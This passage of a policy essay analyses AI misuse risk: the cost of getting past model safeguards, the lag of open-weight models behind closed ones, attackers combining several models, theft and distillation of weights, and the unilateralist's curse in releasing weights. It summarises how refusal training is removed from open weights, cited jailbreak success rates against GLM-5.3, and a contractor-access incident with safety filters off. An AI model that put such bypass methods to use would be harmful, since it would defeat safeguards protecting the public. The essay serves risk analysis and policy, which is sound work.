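| C (open-weight) | 80 | $0 |
| D | 60 | $50 |

A harm that requires a capability of 70 costs an attacker nothing, because model C is capable enough. One that requires 90 costs $300, using model B, and one that requires 98 costs $20,000, using model A. A's safeguards therefore protect the public only against harms that require more than 95. Making model D's safeguards a hundred times better would change nothing, because C is both more capable and free. If C's developer releases a new version with a capability of 95, every harm up to that level will cost nothing, and B's safeguards will stop mattering too.

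A model may be good at finding software flaws and mediocre at biology, so each harm needs its own ranking of models. These rankings should reflect the capability that remains once an attacker has got past the safeguards. Some jailbreaks used to make models noticeably worse at their tasks, but Timm and colleagues cite recent evidence that this effect disappears as models become more capable.

Bypassing Model C's safeguards takes essentially no effort because its users have the weights. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, explains that a developer's safeguards come in two parts. The first is a set of filters that check requests and answers, which anyone running the model on their own computers can leave out. The second is the model's training to refuse, which is stored in the weights, and further training can reverse it with little loss of ability.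 Most people would not have to do this training themselves, because others have already published "uncensored" versions of popular open-weight models. Better methods might one day make refusals harder to remove, but only in models not yet released.

Some developers release models with safeguards that are easy to bypass. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, can build complete cyberattacks on its own. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Claude models. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but others found similar weaknesses in the previous version, GLM-5.2. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the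 hacking and sensitive biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2 would help develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did, but that it might resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models.

Even when a model's safeguards cost nothing to remove, an attacker still has to pay for computing. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, had GLM-5.3 build working attacks on the Firefox browser for about $1,000 of computing each. If an attack through a closed model cost about as much to run, the leaderboard's $58 price for jailbreaking Grok would add less than 6% to the bill. A jailbreak that cost $14,000 to find would add only $140 per attack if the attacker used it for a hundred attacks. To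 prevent that, the developer would have to spot and block the jailbreak first, which is possible with a closed model but not with a downloaded one.

### How long restriction lasts

A developer that guards its newest model well, or offers it only to selected partners, can keep a new capability hard for attackers to obtain until an open-weight model catches up. After that, the capability is permanently easy to obtain. The time gained is the open-weight lag, which current estimates put at about three to seven months.

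Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, gives the shortest estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. He takes an open-weight model's score on a general index of AI progress and finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached that score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. An American ban on publishing weights would therefore have left the lag at about three months.

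The lag looks longer for hacking. Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compares GLM-5.3 with closed models on a cybersecurity index kept by the research group Epoch AI. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) finds a lag of four to seven months for two slightly older models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025.

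Epoch AI also finds a shorter lag when it measures overall capability, an average of four months from January to May 2026, so the difference doesn't seem to be due only to different organisations using different tests. Part of the explanation is that the best open-weight model overall was deliberately made worse at hacking. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working attacks and reduced it before releasing the weights. A hacker would do better with GLM-5.3, which came out in August, so the cyber estimate is based on an older model than Raschka's.

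Skills also spread at different speeds, and the order varies. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* (2026), open-weight models were about seven months behind on a test unrelated to hacking, which involved reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, contrary to the usual pattern, was two months closer to the frontier in hacking than in general ability. Its overall ability matched that of a closed model from December 2025, while its cyber ability matched that of one from February 2026.

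The lag also depends on the date of measurement. Kimi was 64 days behind on the day Moonshot published its weights and 93 days behind a month later, although neither it nor Fable 5.1 had changed. The lag grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better model, and then it drops. Raschka counts only closed models that the public can use. If a developer had the same capability months earlier in a private model, his figure understates how long the capability took to spread.

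For cyberattacks, then, a reasonable guess is that restricting a model today delays attackers by four to seven months. The one real case for comparison is Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated attacks on its own and which Anthropic gave only to trusted defenders in spring 2026. Fasano and colleagues describe this as a head start for fixing software before attackers had similar models, and say that such models have arrived with GLM-5.3. That makes the head start about four months, or somewhat longer if GLM-5.3 is slightly weaker than Mythos Preview, as Barry's estimate suggests.

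However, the lag is only the longest that attackers would have to wait. If a closed competitor with weak safeguards reaches the same capability after one month, they wait only that month. In the example with models A to D, B undercuts A's safeguards long before C does. A leading developer could also end the wait in a day by publishing its own weights.

Selling access may shorten the lag too, because it lets competitors distil the model. Rescorla notes that Anthropic has accused several Chinese developers of doing this with Claude, in Moonshot's case through more than 3 million exchanges. If such copying helps open-weight models catch up, a developer that restricts a model to a few partners gains time both by keeping attackers from using it and by keeping competitors from distilling it.

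### Does the attacker need AI?

Many people doubt that this matters much, because few people want to cause a catastrophe and most of those who do lack something other than advice. A biological weapon requires materials, a laboratory and practical skill as well as knowledge, and an attacker is limited by the weakest link among them. Without a laboratory, it makes no difference whether the knowledge costs $14,000 or nothing. The argument is weaker for cyberattacks, where nearly all the work happens on a computer and a model can do much of it.

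But attackers may not need AI's help to find new software flaws. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, wrote in September that criminals were using AI for things like better scam emails. He had seen no increase in attacks through zero-days, which are flaws that the software's maker has not yet fixed. He thinks ordinary criminals don't need to find new flaws while years-old ones still work on so many machines.

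Six weeks later, Lambert was less relaxed in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), written after a wave of announcements of critical flaws in widely used software. He calls the wave "Black October" and says it was when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. But announcing a flaw is different from exploiting it, and many announcements come from people trying to get the flaws fixed. Lambert also says that the strain on emergency response teams looks like "the system working".

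The Firefox experiment seems more telling than either. GLM-5.3 worked from security fixes that Mozilla, Firefox's maker, had published but not yet delivered to users, and it succeeded against six releases of the browser. This used to require a skilled specialist but now costs about $1,000. Sanabria also expects criminals to adopt AI quickly once it can carry out a whole attack. His evidence that they hadn't done so dates from only a few weeks after GLM-5.3 came out, so it is a poor guide to what they will do with similar models.

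The small number of dangerous people is also not very reassuring. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 20 people would attempt a catastrophic attack if they had the means, and that with AI's help each has a 5% chance of succeeding in a given year. The chance that at least one succeeds is 64%. If the shortage of laboratories and materials cuts each person's chance to 0.5%, the total falls to about 10%. That is a large reduction, but 10% a year is still far too high. For smaller crimes, by contrast, half as many offenders do roughly half as much damage.

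The objection does show whom safeguards can stop. Rescorla argues that well-funded attackers will get what they want from open-weight models, and that the most anyone can do is make them use slightly older models and pay for their own computers. Other people would fail even with the best model. Safeguards on closed models work against the people in between, who could succeed with the newest model but not with an older open-weight one. For any particular harm, that group disappears once an open-weight model is good enough to help cause it. Rescorla concludes that governments should put more effort into limiting the damage from misuse.

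### Using several models together

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) showed in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that an attacker can also combine several models to do harmful things that none of them would do alone. A developer that tests only its own model may therefore correctly find it safe and still miss the harm someone could do by combining it with others.

This changes the formula. The attacker now chooses among sets of models, and pays

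cost(c) = the lowest cost among all sets of models that together have a capability of at least c

An attacker who can combine models can still use just one, so being able to combine them may reduce the least effort an attack takes but can't increase it. The least effort needed with any single model is therefore an upper limit, and anyone who relies on it may overestimate how safe the public is.

The number of possible combinations also grows quickly with the number of models. With four models there are 11 ways to use two or more together, and with ten there are 1,013. Most of these will be useless to an attacker, but a new developer can now add to the risk even if its model is neither the cheapest nor the most capable. In the earlier example, model D made no difference because C was better and free. But if D is good at something C is bad at, an attacker may be able to use both to cause a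 harm that would be impossible with either alone, so D's safeguards matter again.

The open-weight lag is less reassuring for the same reason. An open-weight model might not need to reach capability c by itself if an attacker can get the missing help from a well-guarded closed model without revealing the purpose. How much this shortens the lag must depend on the harm, particularly on how much of the work looks innocent on its own.

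A closed developer can at least watch for suspicious patterns in what its customers ask, but the volume of traffic makes them hard to find. Rescorla doubts that developers can catch everyone who copies their models, even when the copying takes millions of exchanges, because OpenAI alone was reportedly answering more than 2 billion queries a day in 2025. Someone combining models for an attack might need only a few hundred exchanges, and the developer would have to pick those out from billions of ordinary requests without knowing what the same person was asking another model.

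## Theft: does one well-guarded project beat several?

An attacker who steals a model's weights no longer has to get past its safeguards. People who want to merge the leading Western AI companies into one project often argue that this would make theft less likely. Their argument has three premises:

1. A thief has to steal only one leading model to do serious harm.
2. Each extra project gives thieves another way in.
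3. One project can afford better security than any of several smaller ones.

All three premises are plausible, but they leave out that a merger might also change how large the project is and how much other countries want to steal from it.

### Is one stolen model enough?

Someone who wants help with a cyberattack can use any model that is capable enough, so it hardly matters to them whether they rob the best developer or the third best. But a government trying to catch up with the leader gains only by stealing models better than its own. If its models are five months behind the leader's, it gains five months by robbing the leader, three by robbing a company that is two months behind, and nothing by robbing one that is six months behind. A new company that far behind therefore doesn't give the government another target.

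A merger might also make each theft more damaging. Forethought's note on merging Western projects (last updated March 2025) points out that one project could pool everyone's computing power and so develop AI faster, though bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas might slow it down. If the merged project did pull ahead, a thief would gain a bigger lead by stealing from it than from any of the separate companies. Even if merging halved the chance of theft, the expected damage would rise if each theft did more than twice as much harm.

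A stolen model also loses its value quickly if it is already on sale, because open-weight models currently catch up in about three to seven months. An unreleased model is worth more to a thief, who gains the time before its release as well.

### Projects and people

Forethought accepts that, other things being equal, a merged project would be harder to steal from, because it would have fewer security systems that could fail and perhaps fewer models to guard. But some opportunities for theft depend on the number of people and buildings rather than the number of projects, and a merger doesn't reduce those unless the new project is smaller than the old ones combined.

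Suppose that in a given year a thief has a 2% chance of breaking into each project's central systems, and a 0.01% chance of getting the weights through each employee, by bribery, blackmail or trickery. These numbers are made up. If all the chances are independent, then with m projects and s employees in total, the chance of at least one theft is

1 − 0.98ᵐ × 0.9999ˢ

The last two columns of the table show what happens if a stronger attacker is two or five times as likely to succeed by every route.

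| | Original attacker | Twice as likely to succeed | Five times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs of 100 people | 8.7% | 16.7% | 37.3% |
| One project of 300 | 4.9% | 9.6% | 22.5% |
| One project of 1,000 | 11.3% | 21.4% | 45.4% |

Merging the three labs nearly halves the risk of theft if the new project hires nobody else. Having one fewer project lowers the risk about as much as 200 more employees raise it, so the merged project stays safer than the three labs until it has about 700 people.

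Some readers of the note thought it unfair to compare three small labs with one big project. They argued that, with the same total resources, a merged project should be less exposed because its security staff have to check one set of software libraries instead of three. The reply was that a government that merged the labs to beat China would probably also add money and staff. Both points seem right, but the second is more an argument against growth than against merging. Three separate labs with 1,000 employees between them would face a risk of 14.8%, compared with 11.3% for one project of that size. So the merger causes the extra risk only if the labs would have stayed small without it.

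The number of employees is also a poor measure of exposure, since most of them may never need access to the weights. If only 50 of the 1,000 had access, and the other 950 posed no risk, the merged project's risk would fall to 2.5%. A project can reduce the risk of theft more by restricting its own staff's access than by absorbing two competitors.

Another objection to the note was that several projects can never be nearly as secure as one, because they are only as secure as the weakest. If a thief can try every project, this understates the problem. Three projects with risks of 1%, 2% and 10% have a combined risk of 12.7%. But a merged project's risk would depend on whose security it inherited. It might be 1% if the project adopted the best company's practices, or 10% if it kept the worst company's systems. Bringing the worst company down from 10% to 2% would cut the combined risk to 4.9%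 without any merger.

### How attackers would respond

Each column of the table uses the same attacker for every row, which favors the merged project. Forethought expects that a single Western project might attract more serious attacks, and earlier. If the attacker is twice as likely to succeed, the merged project of 300 faces a risk of 9.6%, compared with 8.7% for the three labs facing the original attacker. Merging loses its advantage once the attacker's chances rise by a factor of about 1.8.

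Whether a merger would provoke that much extra effort depends on how hard foreign intelligence services are already trying. If China's best hackers already treat American AI companies as a top priority, they may have little effort left to add. If AI is one target among many, the announcement of a single national project could quickly make it a priority. Outsiders can't easily tell which is true. The lack of any confirmed theft of weights is consistent with a half-hearted effort, a serious one that failed, or one that succeeded unnoticed.

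Early attacks are a problem because the project would have less time to build its defences. An early thief would get a weaker model, so the loss may be smaller, but Forethought worried that strong security might not be in place before models became dangerous, with or without a merger. That now looks like a good guess. In spring 2026, Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview dangerous enough to restrict to trusted partners, and no one, including Anthropic, had security that could reliably keep out a capable state.

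Better security also deters some thieves more than others. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a stolen model is worth $50 million to a criminal gang and $5 billion to a government, and that merging raises the cost of stealing it from $20 million to $200 million. The merger would deter the gang but not the government. Forethought concludes that a merger is more likely to stop dangerous AI from spreading to many groups than to stop China from getting it, because China is among the most competent thieves and would also have the most to gain. Forethought also says it isn't clear whether a merger would make theft less likely overall.

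### How secure are the developers now?

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), a report from the American research institute RAND, provides the usual standard for measuring security. It defines five levels, each by the kind of attacker a developer should be able to stop.

| Security level | Attackers the developer should be able to stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy opportunities |
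| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable state hackers |
| 5 | Those hackers' top-priority operations |

The levels cover physical as well as digital attacks. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* counts 38 methods of attack in RAND's analysis and says that the best current practice at AI companies doesn't reach level 5. Even level 5 doesn't guarantee that an attack will fail. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes it as security that "could plausibly thwart" attackers whose expertise is years ahead of anything publicly known.

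On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both at or just below level 3 (summarised in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems, and Reuters could not confirm the story.

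The objection gives reason to doubt the exact rating, but probably not the broad conclusion. According to Faisal, Anthropic wrote in its August risk report that sophisticated insiders, and state attackers using chains of new zero-days, were outside the scope of its current protections. It added that no leading developer was secure against them. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a mid-2026 essay, also puts the leading companies at roughly level 3.

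A company at level 3 should usually keep criminals out, so having three such companies instead of one adds only a little to the risk from criminals. The number of companies may also not matter much against a determined state, because the state would probably succeed even if there were only one. If it has a 95% chance of stealing a model from any one company, having three companies raises its chance of getting at least one model from 95% to 99.99%. The number of companies matters most when the chance of theft is between these extremes. For example, if the chance is 42% for any one company, the chance of at least one theft among three is 80%.

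So merging three companies at level 3 into one project at level 3 would do little to stop theft by a state, the threat that most supporters of a merger have in mind. Better security would help. If each company's risk from a state fell from 95% to 2%, the combined risk for three would be 5.9%, and merging them would then lower it only to 2%. The case for a merger therefore depends mostly on the third premise, that one project could reach a level of security that several could not.

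### Does better security require a merger?

A single project might be better protected against theft than several, for two reasons. It would have a bigger security budget than any one of the companies it replaced, and it would probably work closely enough with the US government to get the government's best protection. Forethought replies that the government could provide the same protection to several companies or require them to have it, and that companies would comply because they stand to make so much money. Research could also make strong security cheaper for everyone.

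Who is right depends partly on what the money is for. Secure chips and software are expensive to design, but several companies can use the same designs. Companies have to pay for guards, vetted staff and hardened buildings at every site. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes a national programme covering hardware, software, personnel and facilities that would make level 5 available to both industry and government. Thiergart's standard is meant for AI data centres in general. Companies that used the same designs would share any flaws in them, but if one theft is enough to do the damage, shared flaws add little to the combined risk.

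In the earlier example, suppose common standards halved both risks for the three labs of 100, to 1% per project and 0.005% per employee. The combined risk would be 4.4%, slightly lower than the 4.9% for a merged project of 300 with the old security. Merging the labs and adopting the standards would reduce it to 2.5%. If only one were possible, the standards would be the better choice, especially since a merger might provoke stronger attacks.

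RAND describes four ways to bring this about. The government could enforce standards on developers of high-risk models, or it could let developers sell to federal agencies only if they met the standards. An industry consortium could certify companies. Companies could also regulate themselves, with the government helping to set standards and share intelligence about attackers. Only the first option would bind a company that neither wanted government customers nor cared about certification, and such a company is the main concern if any one theft is enough.

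The record so far supports doubts that several companies will be made secure. RAND published its security levels in 2024, and at the end of 2026 two of the richest developers were still around level 3. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* calls for the company to improve its preparedness "quickly and dramatically" and lists the theft of models among the dangers. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the companies could do much more and that the government should require it. Strong security slows researchers down, so a company that adopts it alone may lose ground to its competitors.

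But the same government that has not yet imposed level 4 on three companies would have to run or supervise a single project. Forethought notes that good versions of both arrangements depend on the US government doing its job well, so when one is available, the other usually will be too. It also admits that its authors are not security experts, and that one of the main ways its overall conclusion could be wrong is if only a single project can be made secure enough.

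A single secret project is also vulnerable to leaks by its own staff. People often take the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, as the model for a national AI project. It employed more than 100,000 people under strict secrecy, but one of its physicists, Klaus Fuchs, passed details of the bomb's design to the Soviet Union.

### Using a restricted model without stealing it

In April 2026 a group of outsiders gained access to Mythos Preview while Anthropic was limiting it to selected partners. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), they got in partly through the login of someone who worked for a contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models. The group had been using the model regularly, though reportedly not for hacking. Details from a data breach at another company, the AI recruiting and training startup Mercor, helped them find the model.

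Anthropic described what appears to be the same incident in its August risk report. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. The access lasted several weeks, and for about two of those weeks it included Mythos Preview without the filters that normally block dangerous questions about biology.

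Nobody took the weights. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing about it, which it could not have done if the weights had been stolen. But it learned of the problem from an outside tip. Without that tip, the group might have kept its access for much longer, and a few weeks would have been enough time to ask the model a dangerous question.

Better protection for the weights would not have kept these people out, because they never needed the weights. A merger might not have either, because one large project would also need outside firms to test its models and prepare its training data. People at those firms would add to its exposure in much the same way as employees do, so s in the formula above should include every contractor with a login. Moving that work inside the project would make these people easier to supervise, but they would still count towards s.

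### Copying a model through its answers

Competitors can also gain much of a model's ability without stealing its weights, by distilling it, which means training their own model on its answers. They can collect those answers as paying customers, however well the weights are guarded.

In September 2026 three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, published a joint advisory on the practice. They accuse six companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of extracting billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They say, for instance, that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew about the extraction.

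The advisory followed a White House memo in April. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, warned in the memo that such campaigns let foreign companies release models that seem to match American ones at a fraction of the cost.

According to the NSA, CISA and the FBI, the companies get around American developers' bans on Chinese users by sending requests through resellers and a grey market of intermediaries known as "transfer stations". They also buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of programmers. When a developer blocks one route, their software switches to another.

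The traffic is hard to spot partly because the companies spread it across many accounts. Lawfare reports that Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges with Claude by Chinese laboratories, through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a legitimate heavy user could easily exceed.

It is less clear how much the copying has helped. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy, but a list of the models that a company copied from doesn't show how much worse its own model would have been otherwise. Some details in the advisory are also odd. The agencies say that DeepSeek copied from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but the first version of R1 came out in January 2025, GPT-5 in August and Sonnet 4.5 in September. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models,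 or they may have the dates wrong. The list for Moonshot also includes an open-weight model that OpenAI published for anyone to download. These oddities don't cast much doubt on whether the campaigns took place, since several developers reported them separately, but they are a reason not to rely on the advisory for how much the campaigns mattered.

Distillation is also slower and less complete than theft. A thief gets the whole model at once, while a company that distils one has to collect its answers, pay for the training, and accept a copy that may be worse than the original. But distillation limits how long good weight security can preserve a lead in models that are on sale. If competitors can copy most of a model's useful abilities within a few months by asking it questions, guarding its weights perfectly for two years protects much less than two years' advantage.

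The number of projects matters for distillation mainly because it affects how much of the traffic each company can see. Three companies that don't share records each see only part of a campaign, and the agencies say the Chinese companies split their requests among providers for this reason. A single seller would see all the requests to American models, except whatever resellers concealed. Three companies could see nearly as much if they compared records, which is one of the advisory's main recommendations. Another is to alter answers slightly when a company suspects copying, so that they are less useful for training. That could hurt honest customers who are wrongly suspected, and with 670 exchanges per account there might be many of them.

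More sellers also give a copier more models to choose from. According to the advisory, the Chinese companies try to take the best features of each American model, and MiniMax trained its M2 model on answers from both Claude and Gemini. If one developer stopped all copying of its model, the copier could still train on answers from competing models, and would lose only what the protected model did better than the rest.

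A single project that sold no access to anyone would end distillation of its models. But nobody else could use the models, and other countries would lose their cheapest way to keep up. A government that can buy millions of answers through intermediaries has less need to steal the weights than one that can get none. A closed national project should therefore expect more determined thieves than today's companies face, and would need close to level 5 security before it had a model worth stealing.

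## Release: when one party's decision is enough

A developer that prevents every theft of its model can still choose to release it. If five developers have models of similar ability and one publishes its weights, the other four can no longer stop anyone from getting that ability.

This can happen even if all five mean well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider groups in which any member can take a step that affects everybody. If each member relies on its own judgement, the step is taken whenever the most optimistic member favours it, which they call the unilateralist's curse. In the 1850s, for example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia, and only one had to decide that a few would do little harm. A landowner named Thomas Austin did, and the rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas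 of farmland.

### The most optimistic party decides

Let V be the true value to the world of releasing a model, which is negative if the release would do more harm than good. Nobody knows V. Each party forms an estimate, V + d, where d is a random error, and releases the model if its estimate is positive. If F(x) is the chance that an error is smaller than x, a party wrongly releases a harmful model with probability

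p = 1 − F(−V)

If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of n parties does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − F(−V)ⁿ

This is the earlier formula for at least one failure, with a misjudgement in place of a break-in.

Suppose V = −1 and errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A single party would release the model 16% of the time. The chance that at least one party releases it is 58% with five parties and 82% with ten, even though none of them is biased or selfish. The average estimate stays around −1 however many parties there are, but the highest of five estimates averages +0.16, and the highest of ten averages +0.54. Auctions have the same problem, because the winning bidder is often the one who overestimated the prize the most.

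The result depends on how harmful the release is relative to the errors in people's estimates. If V were −3 and the errors stayed the same, the chance that at least one of five parties releases the model would be less than 1%. If the errors were also three times as large, the chance would be back to 58%. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, argues that large errors are likely when the danger is a rare disaster. There is little data on such events, so people have to rely on theories that differ, as seems to be the case with catastrophic risk from AI.

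### Four remedies, and the opposite mistake

The parties could pool what they know. If all five share their estimates and act on the average, they release the harmful model only 1.3% of the time. But some of the evidence may be too dangerous or too commercially valuable to share, and people who have seen the same evidence can still disagree.

They could also give the decision to one party. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately silly rule that lets only the tallest person in the group decide. Even this rule cuts the risk from 58% to 16%, because the group no longer acts on its highest estimate. But it leaves everyone exposed to that person's mistakes.

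Or they could defer to the group. If three of the five must agree, the risk is 3%. A large group of biologists did something like this in 1974, when they stopped their research on recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different organisms) until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until a conference in February 1975 agreed on guidelines.

Parties that can't communicate can still each demand a more favourable estimate before acting. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best thresholds for when V is as likely to be positive as negative and usually lies between −1 and 1. In a group of two, each party should act only on an estimate above 0.54, and in a group of four, only on an estimate above 1. For four parties, this cuts the chance of releasing the harmful model from 50% to 9%, but raises the chance of missing a release with a true value of +1 from almost zero to 6%.

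Requiring more parties to agree has a similar cost.

| Parties who must agree (out of 5) | Chance of releasing a harmful model (V = −1) | Chance of withholding a beneficial one (V = +1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 18% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 3% | 3% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 18% |
| 5 | 0.01% | 58% |

When all five parties must agree, each has a veto, so the most pessimistic one decides. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse. One example they give is the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution.

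A simple majority makes sense if the two mistakes are equally bad. Suppose harmful and beneficial models are equally common and the chances in the table hold. Then requiring four of the five parties to agree is better than requiring three if a mistaken release is more than about five times as damaging as a mistaken refusal. Requiring all five is better than requiring four only if it is more than about 150 times as damaging. Someone who thinks a bad release could kill millions might accept that ratio for a few models, but would struggle to defend it for most.

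### What the simple model leaves out

Real developers can see what the others are doing. Under the same assumptions about V as before, a party that knows only its own estimate of +0.5 should expect the release to be worth +0.25. If it learns that four others judged the release harmful, it should expect about −0.7 and hold back. So a party that takes the others' judgement seriously can avoid much of the curse without a vote. But it needs to know why they held back, because if they did it to protect their sales, it has learned nothing about the danger.

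Errors are also unlikely to be independent, because developers read the same research and run similar tests. If the correlation between any two parties' errors is 0.5 rather than zero, the chance that at least one of five releases the harmful model falls from 58% to 41%, but the chance that three of them agree to release it rises from 3% to 11%. As with the custodians of a key, shared errors lower the risk when one failure is enough to cause harm and raise it when several are needed.

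A broader objection is that people who ignored the consensus have done a great deal of good. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* gives the examples of Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands, and Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape from slavery. It argues that society already punishes dissent enough, and that a general rule of conformity would only slow progress. Bostrom and colleagues accept that the curse may have done more good than harm so far, by offsetting excessive deference to authority, but they suspect that we remember the successes better than the failures.

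I would add a distinction that the historical examples tend to hide.

If Semmelweis had been wrong, doctors would have washed their hands unnecessarily until someone noticed the mistake. Many of the risks that lone innovators take are like this, and society has ways of catching the failures. For example, Armstrong argues that a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug that might have side effects should pass it on, even if other researchers wouldn't, because it will then go through years of trials designed to find such problems. Armstrong thinks the unilateralist's curse matters most where no such checks exist, and he lists future AI among those cases.

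### Weights cannot be recalled

A closed model goes through something like those later trials, because its developer can change or withdraw it after release. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and both were offline worldwide for 18 days, as the R Street Institute's *Model Panic* recounts. The institute, a think tank that opposes such restrictions, complains that the order helped Chinese developers of open-weight models. It may have, but it also showed that a government can reverse a closed model's release within days, which would have been impossible if the weights had already been on thousands of computers.

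By contrast, a decision to withhold weights is never final. Any of the five developers can decide against publishing in March and change its mind in June. If all five reconsidered every three months and made independent errors each time, the chance that at least one had published the harmful model after four rounds would be 97%. If publishing required a majority vote each time, the chance would be 12%. Real parties tend to repeat their earlier errors, so both figures are too high, but the risk still grows with each new decision.

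A party tempted to publish can also argue that somebody else will publish anyway. The model partly supports this. If one of five parties has a favourable estimate but holds back, there is still a 50% chance that one of the other four will publish. With ten parties, the chance is 79%. One party's restraint may therefore delay publication by only a few months. But those months can be useful for fixing vulnerable software, and if every party accepts the argument, they make it true by acting on it.

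Something similar happens when developers compare a new model with what is already public. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes broad agreement that people should judge openness by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of closed models and existing technology. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tested the larger one on practical biology questions. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the model scored just 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and that open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. OpenAI's testers concluded that releasing the model could add new capabilities for biological harm.

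Marginal risk is the right thing to measure for a single decision, since withholding a model achieves little if an equally dangerous one is already available to download. But the baseline for comparison moves with every release. If each developer allows itself to go 2 points beyond the best public model, ten releases will raise the public level by 20 points, even though each developer took only a small step.

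### The case for publishing

V is still probably positive for most models, and a rule that made release difficult would lose the benefits of publishing their weights. Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) defends open weights. It appeared on 24 July, after reports that the White House might ban Chinese open-weight models. By 3 August, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed it, including Nvidia, Meta, Amazon, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation.

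The signatories argue that open weights let hospitals, universities and small companies build on advanced models without training their own or paying the highest prices for every task. They say customers can keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier, and competition lowers prices and spreads the gains. Outside researchers, they add, can examine a model for flaws that its developer missed or kept quiet about, and people who defend computer systems can run it themselves.

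The strongest safety argument from supporters of open models is that closed models can fail too. If everyone relies on a few closed models, each becomes a single point of failure, and a few companies control a critical technology. Someone who worries mainly about those companies abusing their control could reasonably accept a higher risk of misuse by others to avoid that concentration.

The signatories also concede that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they conclude that governments should not prohibit open weights. They defend open weights as a category, while the curse concerns particular models, so someone could agree with nearly all of the letter and still not know whether to publish a model that was very good at designing viruses.

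Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied three days later that the company had never sought a ban and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He doubted that wide access always helps defenders more than attackers. He wrote that in biology, an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defending against it would take years. He proposed mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release.

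In the model, good tests make everyone's errors smaller. If they halved the standard deviation of those errors, the chance that at least one of five parties would release the harmful AI model would fall from 58% to 11%, and nobody would need a veto. But the parties would then share any blind spots in the tests. The tests would also have to cover every country with capable developers, as Amodei acknowledges. More generally, Bostrom and colleagues point out that if each country sets its own laws, the most permissive country decides for everyone.

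The American government has begun to act as a gatekeeper, but mostly for models that developers can still withdraw. OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to trusted partners at the government's request, according to Center for AI Safety's *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*. In August, Transformer's *A secret AI framework won’t work* reported that the government's voluntary pre-release testing programme exempted open-weight models, though officials were apparently considering whether to include them. That exemption is hard to justify on safety grounds, because open-weight releases are the only ones that nobody can undo.

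### Judgement or business?

The companies with the most capable models currently keep their weights private. A developer thinking of publishing its own weights should take their restraint seriously if the reason for it is that each company has judged publication too dangerous, but not if the reason is that they sell access.

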